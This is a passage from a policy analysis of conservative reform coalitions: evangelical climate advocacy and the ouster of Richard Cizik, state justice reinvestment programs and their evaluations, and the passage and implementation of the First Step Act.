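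Cizik still drew criticism after withdrawing his name. That May, when Vanity Fair featured him in its "Green Issue", Dobson warned his radio audience that evangelical environmentalism would divide the movement and "destroy the U.S. economy." In March 2007 Dobson, Perkins and 23 others asked the association's board to rein Cizik in or encourage him to resign, citing his "relentless campaign" on global warming.

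The board did neither. It reaffirmed its commitment to caring for the environment and took no action against Cizik, Religion News Service (2007) reported. None of the letter's signers belonged to the association, according to Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007), and its interim president, Leith Anderson, had already publicly defended Cizik.

Cizik stayed for another 21 months, then resigned in December 2008, about a week after telling National Public Radio that he was "shifting" on gay unions and believed in civil unions for same-sex couples. In its main policy statement, the association had opposed giving other households the legal standing of a family. Anderson said in Christianity Today's *Richard Cizik Resigns from the National Association of Evangelicals* (2008) that this time the complaints had come from the association's own members, most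 of whom cared more about marriage than about climate.

The association forced Cizik out immediately because of his remark about civil unions. The introduction to Bean and Teles's 2015 study blurs this by saying that he was forced out after he led the climate effort, but their later article, *God and Climate*, gives the remark as the reason. The climate fight may well have weakened him beforehand. Colson called him a "polarizing figure", and Perkins blamed his shift on the "green door of environmentalism".

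Colson's position shows how little a reputation earned on one issue helps on another. After three decades of ministry, he had the authority to tell conservatives that their prison policy was wrong. Climate campaigners could not draw on that authority, and Colson used his standing against them. He had signed a free-market declaration on the environment in 2000 and went on to sign the letter of January 2006.

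Colson was not hostile to environmental concern in general. He did not sign the 2007 letter against Cizik, and after Cizik's resignation he told Christianity Today that evangelicals needed to be "more environmentally conscious". He objected to the way activists had politicized the issue and pushed others aside. Colson had disagreed with other religious conservatives only on prisons, while Cizik had already lost much of their goodwill over climate when he broke with them on marriage.

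### Convening power and mobilized power

Bean and Teles argue that the Evangelical Climate Initiative failed because it had almost no mobilized power, meaning an organized base of supporters willing to fight for a policy when opponents attack it. In their view, it did have a good deal of convening power, the ability to bring leaders together and collect their signatures.

Bean and Teles rely partly on interviews by the scholar Katharine Wilkinson, who found that few signers would do much beyond signing. One called himself "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". Another source told her that the funders had hoped for an army of zealots and got a handful. According to Bean and Teles, none of the prominent pastors who signed would publicly criticize Dobson for attacking Cizik.

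Some evangelicals did speak up. Anderson had signed the climate statement, and he defended Cizik by name. Christianity Today, whose editor had also signed, ran an editorial in 2007 asking evangelicals to stop questioning one another's credentials. More than 50 evangelicals wrote in support of Cizik's work after he resigned. Bean and Teles say the attacks made it harder to recruit new signers, yet the Evangelical Climate Initiative later claimed over 300 in *Climate Change an Evangelical Call To Action*. That is a high number for a collapsing campaign, but it fits Bean and Teles's broader point that getting signatures was the easy part of the campaign.

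Pastors had reason to be cautious. Joel Hunter, who appeared in the initiative's television advertisement, led a Florida church of more than 20,000 people, where his assistant pastor for environmental work avoided mentioning climate change for fear of putting members off. In a 2005 poll that the Evangelical Environmental Network paid for, about three-quarters of evangelicals supported causes such as reducing global warming or protecting wilderness, but only about a quarter supported them strongly, which left few who cared enough to defend the signers.

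Peter Illyn, a former pastor who had worked on the Endangered Species Act campaign, thought the network was appealing to the wrong people. Evangelicals have no hierarchy, and he counted "100,000 gatekeepers", meaning local pastors. Opponents only had to start an argument about climate, not win it, because a busy pastor would then choose a less troublesome cause, such as digging a well in Africa. Illyn instead worked with students at Christian colleges, taking them into nature and then to Washington to meet their representatives.

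Alexis Chase, an Episcopal priest who ran an energy program for churches in Georgia, never saw the national leaders' ideas reach a congregation. She made progress by offering churches energy audits and teaching members to cut their bills. At the end of one course, her organization gave participants a telephone number. Members of five Southern Baptist churches then called their electric cooperative to oppose three planned coal plants, though nobody had asked them to take a position on climate change. Two of the projects were later abandoned, which Bean and Teles attribute partly to the calls.

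This kind of work is slow, and Ball said foundations would rarely pay for it; they wanted help with a particular bill. He estimated that connecting a local evangelical base to a policy fight would take at least three to five years, longer than most grants lasted. Prison Fellowship had been at work for 27 years when Congress passed the prison rape law.

### Would a larger base have been enough?

Bean and Teles also write that the threat to the evangelicals' Republican partners is enough by itself to explain the backlash, which makes their first explanation look less important. If that threat was enough, an anchor group would have vetoed any serious climate effort among evangelicals, however many churchgoers supported it.

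Duke's recollections support this. He said "it was actually the fiscal conservatives who were more concerned" than the religious ones, and that they raised most of the early complaints about Cizik in 2004 and 2005, before the initiative had published any signatures. The complaints came from the Heritage Foundation and a regular lunch hosted by the conservative organizer Paul Weyrich.

Duke also mentioned another motive, which was that Cizik's fame undercut the Southern Baptists' claim to speak for evangelicals in Washington. They would have resented that whatever the issue. *Who are American evangelical Protestants and why do they matter*, a review of research on evangelicals and climate by Veldman, Wald and colleagues, lists both motives. But it cites Bean and Teles for the pressure from economic conservatives, so it does not independently confirm that motive.

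The comparison with prisons can't separate the two explanations, because prison reform both had a base of volunteers and faced no anchor group. Bean and Teles say that evangelical prison reformers knew those volunteers would defend them. But the prison rape law never tested this, because no member of Congress voted against it and Dobson's and Perkins's organizations eventually joined the coalition. The campaign for the Endangered Species Act seems to have done well with very little support when its opponents did not fully mobilize. These cases suggest that the strength of the opposition mattered more than the size of the base.

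The wider Republican retreat on climate also helps explain why religious conservatives did not carry climate policy. Veldman and colleagues cite a 27-point fall in Republicans' acceptance of climate science between 2007 and 2009. The Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that arose in 2009, threatened any Republican who supported climate legislation with a primary challenge. These pressures came from outside the churches. Bean and Teles themselves write that by the time the House fought over cap and trade in 2009, it was inevitable that the major evangelical organizations would side with their Republican allies.

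A larger base might at least have kept Southern Baptist leaders neutral, if they would have lost support among their own members by attacking Cizik. Bean and Teles say only "perhaps" to this, which seems right because nobody had built such a base in time to find out.

The Evangelical Environmental Network later shifted to campaigning on the harm that air and water pollution does to unborn children, which tied its cause to the one evangelicals cared about most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Evangelical Environmental Network* credits the network with mobilizing conservatives behind federal limits on mercury pollution and behind the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate and energy law of 2022. The network's leader, Mitchell Hescox, sat on the academy commission involved, so this assessment may be generous. No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act.

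## How did nonpartisan experts supply the details of prison reform?

Trusted conservatives could tell a Republican legislator that it was safe to support prison reform, but few could say which laws to change or how many prison beds each change would free. Outside analysts answered those questions through justice reinvestment, a process in which experts analyze a state's prison growth, propose ways to reduce it and direct part of the savings to other uses. The Council of State Governments did this for Texas in 2007. Pew later did similar work in other states, as did two nonprofits, the Vera Institute of Justice and the Crime and Justice Institute. Dagan and Teles report that states paid little or nothing for this help, usually called technical assistance, because Pew and the federal government covered most of the cost.

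### How a state goes through the process

*Reforming Sentencing and Corrections Policy*, an evaluation for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, describes the steps (Harvell, Welsh-Loveman and Love 2016). It usually takes one to two years to get to a new law.

1. Leaders ask for help. Key figures in all three branches of state government commit themselves in writing. In Pennsylvania, a Democratic governor and the Republican leaders of both legislative chambers championed one round of the process, according to the Commonwealth Foundation, a free-market think tank there.
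2. The state sets up a working group from both parties. Members typically include legislators, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, and court and prison officials.
3. Analysts find out what is filling the prisons. They study five to ten years of records on arrests, convictions, admissions, time served, and returns to prison from probation and parole. They also forecast the prison population if nothing changes, which they call the "cost of doing nothing".
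4. The group chooses among policy options, each with an estimated effect on prison numbers and costs, and sends the legislature a bill.
5. The state carries out the law, tracks the results and spends part of the savings on programs such as drug treatment. Federal grants of up to $500,000 support this stage, which usually lasts two to three years.

The analysis calculates the prison population from how many people enter each year and how long they stay. If 10,000 people enter each year and stay for two years on average, the state will hold about 20,000 prisoners. Either shortening the average stay by three months or admitting 1,250 fewer people a year would free 2,500 beds.

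The records show where such cuts are possible. In Kentucky, a quarter of prisoners were serving time for drug offenses, about three-quarters of them for possession or a first trafficking offense. Other states often punished those crimes without prison.

### North Carolina's results

North Carolina had 40,102 prisoners in 2010, and forecasters expected 42,562 by 2015. A 2011 law let probation officers respond to rule-breaking with two or three days in jail. It also required everyone convicted of a felony to spend 9 to 12 months under supervision after release. Because the state had abolished parole in 1994, this requirement raised the number of people under supervision after prison from 4,329 to 11,762.

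By 2015 the state had 37,794 prisoners, 4,768 fewer than forecast, and had closed 11 prisons. It reported saving about $165 million, $123 million of it from closing or converting prisons, and had put about $30 million into the reform's priorities.

Just over half of that gap of 4,768 was projected growth that never happened. The number of prisoners had fallen by 2,308 since 2010. *Ending Mass Incarceration*, a 2013 critique of justice reinvestment by Austin, Cadora and other researchers and advocates, gave reasons to doubt both the avoided growth and the decline. The forecast assumed that admissions would keep rising, though they had peaked in 2009. A later official forecast gave almost the same numbers with and without the law. The plan also moved some 1,200 people convicted of misdemeanors from state prisons to local jails. If all of them had moved by 2015, about half of the decline was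 people held in jail instead of prison.

The law probably had some effect. In the state's preliminary analysis, people who received the short jail stays were less likely to have their probation revoked than similar people who did not.

### From neighborhoods to corrections agencies

Justice reinvestment began as a plan to spend prison money on poor neighborhoods. Susan Tucker and Eric Cadora, who worked at George Soros's foundation, the Open Society Institute, proposed it in *Justice Reinvestment* (2003). They calculated that imprisoning 387 people from The Hill, a neighborhood in New Haven, Connecticut, cost $20 million a year, and asked whether this made the neighborhood any safer. They wanted the state to give local governments the money it would have spent on imprisoning their residents. Cities could spend it on schools, job training or drug treatment, but would have to pay the state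 for anyone they still sent to prison.

Deschutes County, Oregon, had already tried this with juveniles. Under a 1997 law, the state gave the county what the state would have spent to lock up each youth, about $50,000 a year, and the county paid when it used a state institution. Within a year, the county had cut the number of its young people in those institutions by 72 percent.

The Open Society Institute turned to the Council of State Governments to try the idea in Connecticut. Tucker and Cadora cited a state law earmarking $7.5 million for New Haven as a prime example of how the idea could work. But according to Austin and colleagues, the $13.4 million that the legislature appropriated in 2004 went largely to supervision and treatment. Only $1 million was for pilot projects in New Haven and Hartford, and those projects became temporary housing for released prisoners.

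Kansas came closer to the original plan. Analysts there found that one district of Wichita accounted for $11.4 million a year in prison spending. City officials, banks and a hospital planned new housing on the district's abandoned lots, but the 2008 financial crisis stopped the project. The state also gave local supervision programs $4 million on condition that they cut returns to prison by 20 percent within two years. The programs met that target in one year, but budget cuts then affected them too, and the prison population began to grow again.

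Around this time Pew became the main private funder. Tucker and Cadora's circle was leaving the Open Society Institute, which gave up control of the project. Pew was comfortable putting savings back into criminal justice. The Council of State Governments used its work in Texas and Kansas to persuade members of Congress to fund more states. Congress provided the first $10 million in 2010, according to *Reducing Incarceration Rates* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Justice Reinvestment*, an academic review with the same title as the original proposal, Sabol and Baumann (2019) estimate that total federal spending later passed $160 million.

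Sabol and Baumann give two reasons why the program narrowed. First, federal officials wanted to fund methods backed by evidence, and there was evidence for probation and treatment programs but hardly any for investment in neighborhoods. Second, the organizations that won the grants were used to working with state agencies. A staff member at one of them told researchers, "we're not community redevelopment experts".

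Pew chose its language with conservatives in mind. According to Dagan and Teles, its leaders hired a conservative pollster to test messages before settling on "reinvestment". Tucker and Cadora had used the word for rebuilding schools and parks, but Pew used it to mean measuring what the public gets for its money and holding agencies to account, as conservatives had long demanded of schools. Adam Gelb, who directed Pew's effort, explained this focus: "Conservatives hold the cards on this issue." Pew and its partners assumed that liberals would agree once conservatives did.

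Dagan and Teles don't give the poll's results, so it is hard to say how much the wording mattered. The policy had also changed, and better probation was probably easier to sell to Republican legislators than a transfer of money to poor city neighborhoods, whatever either was called.

### Averted growth and real decline

Harvell and colleagues studied the 28 states that joined the federal program between 2010 and 2016. Pew counts 35 because it includes states that took part before the program formally began. Open Philanthropy (2014) noted that counting these earlier states is a common source of confusion. The evaluation found that in 15 of the 18 states with enough data, the 2015 prison population was lower than the forecast for that year without reform.

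A state can pass this test while its prisons keep filling, as South Dakota and Arkansas did:

| State | Prisoners in the year before the law | Forecast for 2015 without reform | Actual number in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 22,492 | 23,230 | 18,789 |
| Georgia | 55,057 | 58,664 | 53,102 |
| South Dakota | 3,546 | 3,942 | 3,588 |
| Arkansas | 16,176 | 19,222 | 17,684 |
| Missouri | 30,833 | 30,777 | 32,330 |

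Together, the 18 states had about 30,600 fewer prisoners than forecast, but only about 9,500 fewer than before their reforms, a decline of 2.3 percent. So roughly two-thirds of the apparent success was averted growth, and that estimate is only as reliable as the forecasts.

Sabol and Baumann found no sign that the evaluators had checked the forecasts' assumptions or past errors. The evaluation was also not fully independent. The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, which ran the program with Pew, paid for the evaluation and had the right to review and approve it. The organizations advising the states supplied the forecasts and commented on the draft.

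The savings are less certain still. Twelve states reported a total of $1.1 billion, about two-thirds of it from South Carolina and Georgia. Georgia's figure, $264 million, is identical to the savings it had projected. Most of the total is spending that states believe they avoided, not money that any agency now has. Estimates based on the average cost of a prisoner also overstate the savings, because about three-quarters of prison spending goes to fixed costs such as salaries and debt, which hardly change until a state closes a prison. Sabol and Baumann cite an estimate that holding one fewer prisoner saves only about a fifth of the average cost.

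Comparing participating states with the others avoids the problem of forecasts. Austin and colleagues found that New York, New Jersey, Michigan and California had reduced their prison populations the most, none of them through a justice reinvestment law. Defenders of the program objected that it had chosen states with unusually fast prison growth. Sabol and Baumann found that only some of the early participants fit that description, and that in 18 of the 35 participating states the decline had begun before the state joined. They extended the comparison to 2016 and found that prison populations still fell faster in the states outside the program, even when California was excluded.

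This doesn't show that the program failed, since the two groups of states may differ in other ways. An unpublished study by William Rhodes and colleagues used a better design. In each of five participating states, it compared the less serious offenders whom the reforms were meant to divert with somewhat more serious offenders, before and after the reforms. Its preliminary results showed reductions in some states and none in others.

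Pew Charitable Trusts' own summary, *35 States Reform Criminal Justice Policies Through Justice Reinvestment*, is more favorable. It reports that the total state imprisonment rate has fallen 11 percent since the reforms began, while crime also declined. But the imprisonment rate includes states that never took part. Sabol and Baumann found no peer-reviewed research on whether the program made the public safer or less safe.

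### The critics' case and the reply

The 2013 critics included Tucker and Cadora, who had proposed justice reinvestment, and James Austin, whose institute had helped run the early state projects. Among their co-authors were Vanita Gupta of the American Civil Liberties Union and Marc Mauer of the Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns against mass imprisonment.

They argued that the program's advisers cared too much about getting a law passed, even a weak one. In West Virginia, local advocates had backed a 2012 bill that would have reduced some drug crimes to misdemeanors. It passed the state Senate unanimously but died in the House. The advocates expected to win the next year because courts had ordered the state to relieve its crowded jails. The justice reinvestment team then arrived with a plan that dropped those changes in favor of treatment and supervision. The team itself forecast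 a prison population of 7,418 in 2018 under the plan, hardly below the 7,531 of 2012.

The critics also objected to where the money went. Pennsylvania's 2012 law directed savings to police, probation, parole and victim services. Arizona promised county probation departments 40 percent of what they saved the state by sending fewer people back to prison, then appropriated nothing and repealed the promise in 2011. South Carolina reported the largest savings of any state, $491 million, but had reported no reinvestment as of 2016. Sabol and Baumann found that none of the participating states had invested in reviving high-incarceration neighborhoods.

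Monitoring was another weakness. Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) counted 32 states that required data collection or performance measures, but only 16 that set up a council to oversee the reforms.

Defenders replied that the program needed legislators, prosecutors and police to agree, and that deeper cuts would have lost their support. That is plausible, though the Senate vote in West Virginia suggests that the advisers sometimes settled for less than they could have won. On reinvestment, they said that state supervision systems had serious faults of their own and that nobody agreed on what worked in neighborhoods.

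They could also have said that the original plan might never have raised enough money. Sabol and Baumann cite Mark Kleiman's estimate that halving the country's prison population would save about $10 billion a year after paying for the treatment this would require. That is about half of one percent of state spending, and legislatures would still have to choose to spend it on poor neighborhoods. The critics' complaint about shallow cuts is therefore stronger than their complaint about reinvestment.

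### What free expertise added

The analysts gave legislators a specific plan for their own state, with an estimate of what it would cost. Few part-time legislatures could have produced one, and opponents could have dismissed an advocacy group's figures more easily. Even the critics called the analysts' methods sophisticated and credited them with bringing conservative politicians into the discussion. Advocates also used the work. Right on Crime promoted the Urban Institute's 2014 assessment to its own audience, and ALEC based model bills on Pew's recommendations.

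Twenty-four of the 28 states in the federal program passed a package of reforms. But these states had asked for help, so many of their leaders were already willing. Sabol and Baumann also found that every state, in the program or not, passed at least one reform of the same type between 2000 and 2016. States did seem to pass reforms faster once the program began. The experts probably did more to help willing states pass better-designed laws sooner than to change anyone's mind.

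The analysts worked for state officials, so their proposals could go only as far as those officials would accept. More than half of state prisoners are serving time for violent crimes, so large reductions in the prison population would require shorter sentences for some of them. Austin and colleagues complained that when analysts did propose substantial cuts to admissions and time served, legislators too often bargained those proposals away first.

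## How did left and right pass the First Step Act, and did their coalition last?

President Trump signed the First Step Act on December 21, 2018. It applies to federal prisons, which then held more than 180,000 people, almost half of them for drug offenses. Conservative and liberal groups had sought a federal law since the Obama years, and they got this one after Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, won over the president. The law is still in force, but the coalition has passed nothing comparable since, and many Republicans have returned to a harder line on crime.

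### What the law changed

The act shortens some sentences and lets prisoners earn credit toward leaving prison sooner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018*, the Bureau of Prisons rates each federal prisoner's risk of committing another crime as minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programs, or 15 if they keep a minimum or low rating over two assessments. At the higher rate, two years of participation earns about one year of credit.

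Prisoners can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start supervised release (supervision in the community after a sentence) up to 12 months early. Generally, only people rated minimum or low risk can use them. The law excludes people convicted of any of dozens of crimes, including many violent and sexual offenses, and anyone with a final deportation order.

The act made four main changes to sentencing:

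- Drug traffickers with one serious earlier conviction face a minimum of 15 years instead of 20, and those with two or more face 25 years instead of life.
- Judges can go below the minimum for more low-level drug offenders, including some with minor criminal records.
- Prosecutors can no longer "stack" gun charges from a single case to trigger a 25-year minimum meant for repeat offenders.
- People sentenced for crack cocaine before a 2010 law reduced the penalties can ask a court to apply that law to them.

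Only the crack provision applies retroactively to people already in prison. But the act also lets any federal prisoner ask a judge for "compassionate release" for extraordinary reasons. Previously, only the Bureau of Prisons could make that request.

### Who joined, and why

Supporters gave different reasons for backing the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Criminal Justice Reform*, issued under a Republican majority, said the bill would reduce reoffending, lower costs and make communities safer. The ACLU and The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, wrote about generations of young black and Latino men lost to their families.

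Ja'Ron Smith (2024), who worked on the First Step Act in the Trump White House, told the Senate that the reforms in Texas and Georgia had inspired it. He credited conservative groups including Right on Crime, the American Conservative Union (ACU), Prison Fellowship and Americans for Prosperity, the activist group of the Koch network of libertarian-leaning donors. On the left, he named the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Families Against Mandatory Minimums (FAMM) and #Cut50, which the commentator Van Jones co-founded.

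The Koch network came late to criminal justice reform, though it often gets credit for changing conservatives' minds. Steven Teles told Frum (2016), in *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*, that Right on Crime and Prison Fellowship had relied on other funders, some of them well to the left, before the network became heavily involved. By 2018 the network had Mark Holden, a senior Koch Industries executive, working on the federal bill.

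Some of the politicians had personal reasons. Kushner's father had spent 14 months in federal prison. Doug Collins, the Georgia Republican who sponsored the House bill, was a pastor who had seen his state's reforms reduce reoffending, according to CNN (2018). His Democratic partner was Hakeem Jeffries of New York. *Durbin Praises Passage Of The First Step Act* (2018), from Senator Dick Durbin's office, lists Senate sponsors split evenly between Republicans (Chuck Grassley, Mike Lee and Lindsey Graham) and Democrats (Durbin, Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse).

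### The quarrel over a prison-only bill

Reformers had long wanted shorter sentences, but Kushner told them that was probably out of reach. Attorney General Jeff Sessions opposed the idea and, as a senator, had helped stop a bipartisan sentencing bill in 2015. So Kushner backed a narrower bill on prison conditions and programs. Collins won over nearly every House Republican by promising to leave sentencing out, according to *How Trump unexpectedly became the star of criminal justice reform* (Caldwell, Jackson and Moe, 2018).

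Many liberals thought this was a bad trade. In May 2018 Durbin, Booker and Kamala Harris circulated a letter against the bill. The Leadership Conference's *Vote “No” on The FIRST STEP Act*, which 108 other organizations signed, warned that:

- an algorithm for rating prisoners could build racial bias into decisions about who gets out;
- the bill gave too much power to Sessions;
- Congress had not provided the money, and the number of halfway houses was shrinking;
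- passing prison reform alone would undermine the Senate's effort to change sentencing too.

Democrats who worked with the White House drew criticism for it. Jones said that attending a prison reform event there in May felt like "political suicide", and people on social media called him and other black participants "Uncle Toms". The Intercept's *Despite Backlash for Working With Trump, Activists Say Prison Reform Can’t Wait* (2018) reports that the panel also included Brooke Rollins of the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Rick Perry, by then energy secretary.

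When Sessions's department tried to add a new mandatory minimum to the draft, Kushner fought to get it out, which gave his new partners some reason to trust him. Jeffries defended the bill within his own party, in a point-by-point reply to the senators' letter and in a closed meeting of House Democrats. Later that month the House passed it 360 to 59, with nearly 70 percent of Democrats in favor.

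The critics then got much of what they wanted in the Senate, because Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, also thought the House bill was too weak. He and Durbin agreed with the White House to add sentencing provisions from their earlier bill.

| Issue | House bill, May 2018 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory minimums | No reductions | Some reductions for future defendants |
| Crack sentences from before the 2010 law | No change | Prisoners can seek a shorter sentence |
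| Use of earned credits | Halfway house or home confinement | Also earlier supervised release |
| Officials' discretion to refuse eligible prisoners | Broad | Much narrower |
| Yearly funding authorized | $50 million | $75 million |
| Many immigration and drug offenders | Excluded from credits | Still excluded |

In December the ACLU and The Leadership Conference changed their position and urged a yes vote. Vanita Gupta, who had criticized justice reinvestment in 2013 for settling for weak laws, signed their letter. In it, the groups objected to the remaining exclusions and the risk ratings, and estimated that more than 3,000 people would stay in prison because most of the sentencing changes did not cover them.

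Both liberal camps could claim some credit. Jeffries's bill proved that a large majority existed, and its liberal opponents kept pressing for sentencing reform. If every liberal group had accepted his bill as it was, Grassley would have found it harder to argue that it needed the additions, though he might have insisted on them anyway, since he had wanted them for years.

### Who could persuade Trump?

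Grover Norquist and David Keene had made reform respectable to politicians who cared what the conservative movement thought. Trump depended much less on that movement. Teles admitted in 2016 that his and Dagan's account assumed a "pre-Trump" Republican Party, in which established conservatives could tell others what the party's position was. Trump also campaigned that year for more stop and frisk, the police practice of searching people on the street.

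Kushner had access to the president through family, and he brought in people Trump might listen to. At a meeting in January 2018, Trump seemed to lose interest in the advocates' statistics until Reed Cordish, an aide to Kushner, told him that nobody was more forgotten than prisoners. This echoed Trump's campaign promise to fight for "forgotten men and women". Trump replied, "You're right," and a few days later told Republican lawmakers to pass a prison bill.

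Trump's biggest fear was a repeat of the Willie Horton case. Horton, a murderer, raped a woman while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison, and a damaging 1988 advertisement used the case against the Democratic presidential candidate. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the bill's leading opponent, kept reminding Trump of the danger. In August, Republican governors who had passed similar laws told Trump how their states had benefited. On September 5, Jones and the celebrity Kim Kardashian West answered each mention of Horton by citing Alice Marie Johnson, a grandmother who had been serving life for a nonviolent drug offense until Trump freed her in June.

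Caldwell and colleagues suggest that Kardashian West alone may have changed Trump's mind, but they date the meeting where she pleaded for Johnson to September, when, by CNN's account, Johnson was already free. Trump had also backed the House bill before that meeting. Her argument probably mattered because it gave him a popular example to set against Horton, and because others had already persuaded him that the issue was worth the trouble.

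Sessions's opposition helped the bill because Trump was angry with him over the Russia investigation and, one person told CNN, liked the idea of overruling him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the surprising surge of hope for US criminal justice reform* lists Sessions's forced resignation in November among the turning points, along with endorsements from the Fraternal Order of Police and the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Trump endorsed the revised bill on November 14.

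Reformers probably could not have planned for a president whose son-in-law had visited his own father in prison, but they had a bill, a list of supportive governors and a coalition ready when that president took office.

### The last concessions and the vote

Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, had refused to hold a vote before the midterm elections because the bill divided Republicans, and he hesitated again afterward. The coalition had mobilized supporters to pressure him, which the evangelical climate campaign had lacked. FreedomWorks, a conservative activist group, organized thousands of calls to his office. Darrell Scott, a black pastor and early Trump supporter, threatened to send hundreds of pastors and activists there. Kushner promoted the bill on Sean Hannity's Fox News program as part of his outreach to right-wing media, described in NPR's *To Gain Support From Republican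 Politicians, Kushner Leveraged Ties With Right-Wing Media* (2018). McConnell announced a vote the next day.

Supporters also made the bill tougher to win votes. They excluded people convicted of certain fentanyl offenses to satisfy police and prosecutors, and made early release harder for some other prisoners to satisfy Senator Ted Cruz of Texas.

In *Fix the First Step Act and Keep Violent Criminals behind Bars*, Senator Tom Cotton argued that the bill would release thousands of dangerous people early. He and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed amendments to exclude more offenders, give victims more say and track rearrests. Cotton's office announced support from the National Association of Police Organizations, so police groups were divided.

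Nineteen people, including Norquist, Jones, Marc Levin and the head of Heritage Action, responded in a joint letter from the ACU (2018) and its allies. They called the amendments "poison pills" and said the wider exclusion would leave almost no one eligible except low-level drug offenders and white-collar criminals. They also said credits would not change when anyone left custody. But the final law allows supervised release up to a year early, so Cotton was right that some prisoners would get out sooner.

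When Cotton called the bill a "jailbreak", two former prosecutors from George W. Bush's Justice Department replied, in a piece carried by Right on Crime, that nobody had ever described them as soft on crime. They were using their law-enforcement credentials to vouch for reform, much as Right on Crime's signatories had used their ideological credentials in 2010.

The Senate rejected the amendments and passed the bill 87 to 12 on December 18, with Graham, one of the sponsors, absent (Congressional Record, 2018). Two days later the House agreed by 358 to 36, with 38 members not voting (Congressional Record, 2018). Fewer House members voted no than in May, even though the bill now included the sentencing provisions that Republicans had considered too dangerous. More members were absent in December, but the president's endorsement had clearly made those provisions safer to support.

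### Releases and reoffending

Crime and Justice News' *First Step Act Released Inmates Had 55% Lower Recidivism Rate* reports that 44,673 people had left federal prison under the act by January 2024. According to Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026), about 4,000 people benefited from the crack provision, well above the 2,600 that supporters had predicted. Before the law passed, the wider exception for low-level drug offenders was forecast to shorten about 2,100 sentences a year.

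Of the people released under the act, 9.7 percent had been rearrested or sent back to federal prison, compared with 44.8 percent of everyone leaving federal prison. The two groups are too different for this comparison to mean much, though the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for shorter sentences, made a similar one when it praised the law.

The act mainly releases people already rated unlikely to reoffend. Suppose 10 percent of low-risk prisoners and 60 percent of high-risk prisoners reoffend whatever the law does. If prisons hold equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35 percent. A law that released only low-risk prisoners would have a rate of 10 percent and appear successful, even if it changed nobody's behavior. The rate also depends on how long people have been out, because someone released six months ago has had less time to be rearrested than someone released three years ago.

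The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) tried to correct for both problems. It estimated that people released before the act, with similar risk ratings and time in the community, would have had a rate of 21.5 percent. The rate under the act was about 55 percent lower than that estimate, and it was lower within each of the four risk levels.

This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the act's programs work. Prisoners who complete programs may be more determined to stay out of trouble than others with the same rating, and the pandemic may also have reduced arrests. *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2023), the first version of the study, had no records on individuals, so it combined published totals with assumptions. It estimated a 37 percent reduction, the figure the Brennan Center cites. Levin, who signed the letter against Cotton's amendments, now works for the council.

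Better data may be slow to appear. The act required the Justice Department to report reoffending rates by program and risk level, but only through 2025.

### Putting the law into practice

The Leadership Conference's warning about halfway houses proved accurate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to leave prison for a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. According to GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), the bureau failed to apply all the credits for 21,190 of them, or 71 percent. Some of these people had court orders or other legal obstacles, but the bureau also did not have enough places. It did not know how many prisoners were overdue to move, and it paid halfway houses late about 70 percent of the time, which made some reluctant to bid for new contracts.

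The law has still moved people out of prisons. In September 2018, 5.2 percent of people in the bureau's custody were in halfway houses or home confinement. The share reached 9.4 percent in 2021, partly because of the pandemic, and was about 8 percent in May 2025.

In March 2025 the Federal Bureau of Prisons, citing its budget, told staff to limit halfway-house placements under the older Second Chance Act to 60 days instead of a year. It withdrew the limit in April. Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser who had served a sentence for contempt of Congress, praised the First Step Act and criticized the bureau's handling of it in *From prison cell to federal reform* (Navarro, 2026). That September the bureau created an office to administer the First Step Act, reporting to the bureau's director (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2026). The administration is unlikely to have created this office if it wanted to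 abandon the act, though the office does not add any halfway-house beds.

### After the crime rise

Low concern about crime had helped the reformers, but that changed in 2020, when murders rose by almost 30 percent. Republicans campaigned heavily on crime in the elections that followed. Ron DeSantis had voted for the House bill as a congressman in May 2018, but while running for president in 2023 he called the act a "jailbreak", as Cotton had, and promised to seek its repeal.

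Efforts to repeal the First Step Act have made no progress. Trump's signature probably protects the law, since a Republican who attacks it is also attacking one of his achievements. But the coalition has achieved little since. In 2021 the House voted by a large margin to end the remaining difference between crack and powder cocaine sentences, but the bill did not pass the Senate. Durbin and Lee are still reintroducing their Smarter Sentencing Act.

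Some states reversed course. Louisiana passed a justice reinvestment package in 2017, then in 2024 abolished parole for most new offenses and required prisoners to serve more of their sentences. In his 2016 interview with Frum, Teles expected reform to be more secure in the states than in Washington, because state politicians had learned that it did not cause crime waves. Louisiana's reversal suggests that a change of governor can quickly undo reforms. Lartey found in 2026 that other states had kept passing them.

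Trump's second term has combined mercy for some prisoners with a tougher approach to crime in general. In February 2025 he put Alice Johnson in charge of recommending pardons. That August he sent the National Guard into Washington, D.C., citing crime, and signed orders against releasing defendants without cash bail. Right on Crime has also recently supported stricter bail. In November 2026, BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* responded to an essay in The Hill that warned of the "siren song of decarceration", although the essay's main figures concerned state prisons.

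Libertarians and sentencing reformers continue to defend the act, often in court. In *Hargrove v. Healy Brief* (Cavedon, 2026), the Cato Institute argued that the act's credits should shorten the time people spend under federal supervision. Some judges had also granted compassionate release to people whose old sentences were far longer than the act would allow. In May 2026, prisoners lost a larger case, *Rutherford v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that this difference could not justify release.

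The ruling worsened the effects of the 2018 compromise on earlier sentences. *A freed man faces life back in prison* (Whitehurst, 2026) describes Patrick Dewayne Smith, whom a judge freed in 2024 after 13 years in prison for a nonviolent drug conviction. He now has two jobs in Tennessee and could be sent back to prison for life. FAMM counts about a dozen people in the same position and says their best hope is clemency from Trump.

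## What did conservative clean-energy groups gain by promoting innovation?

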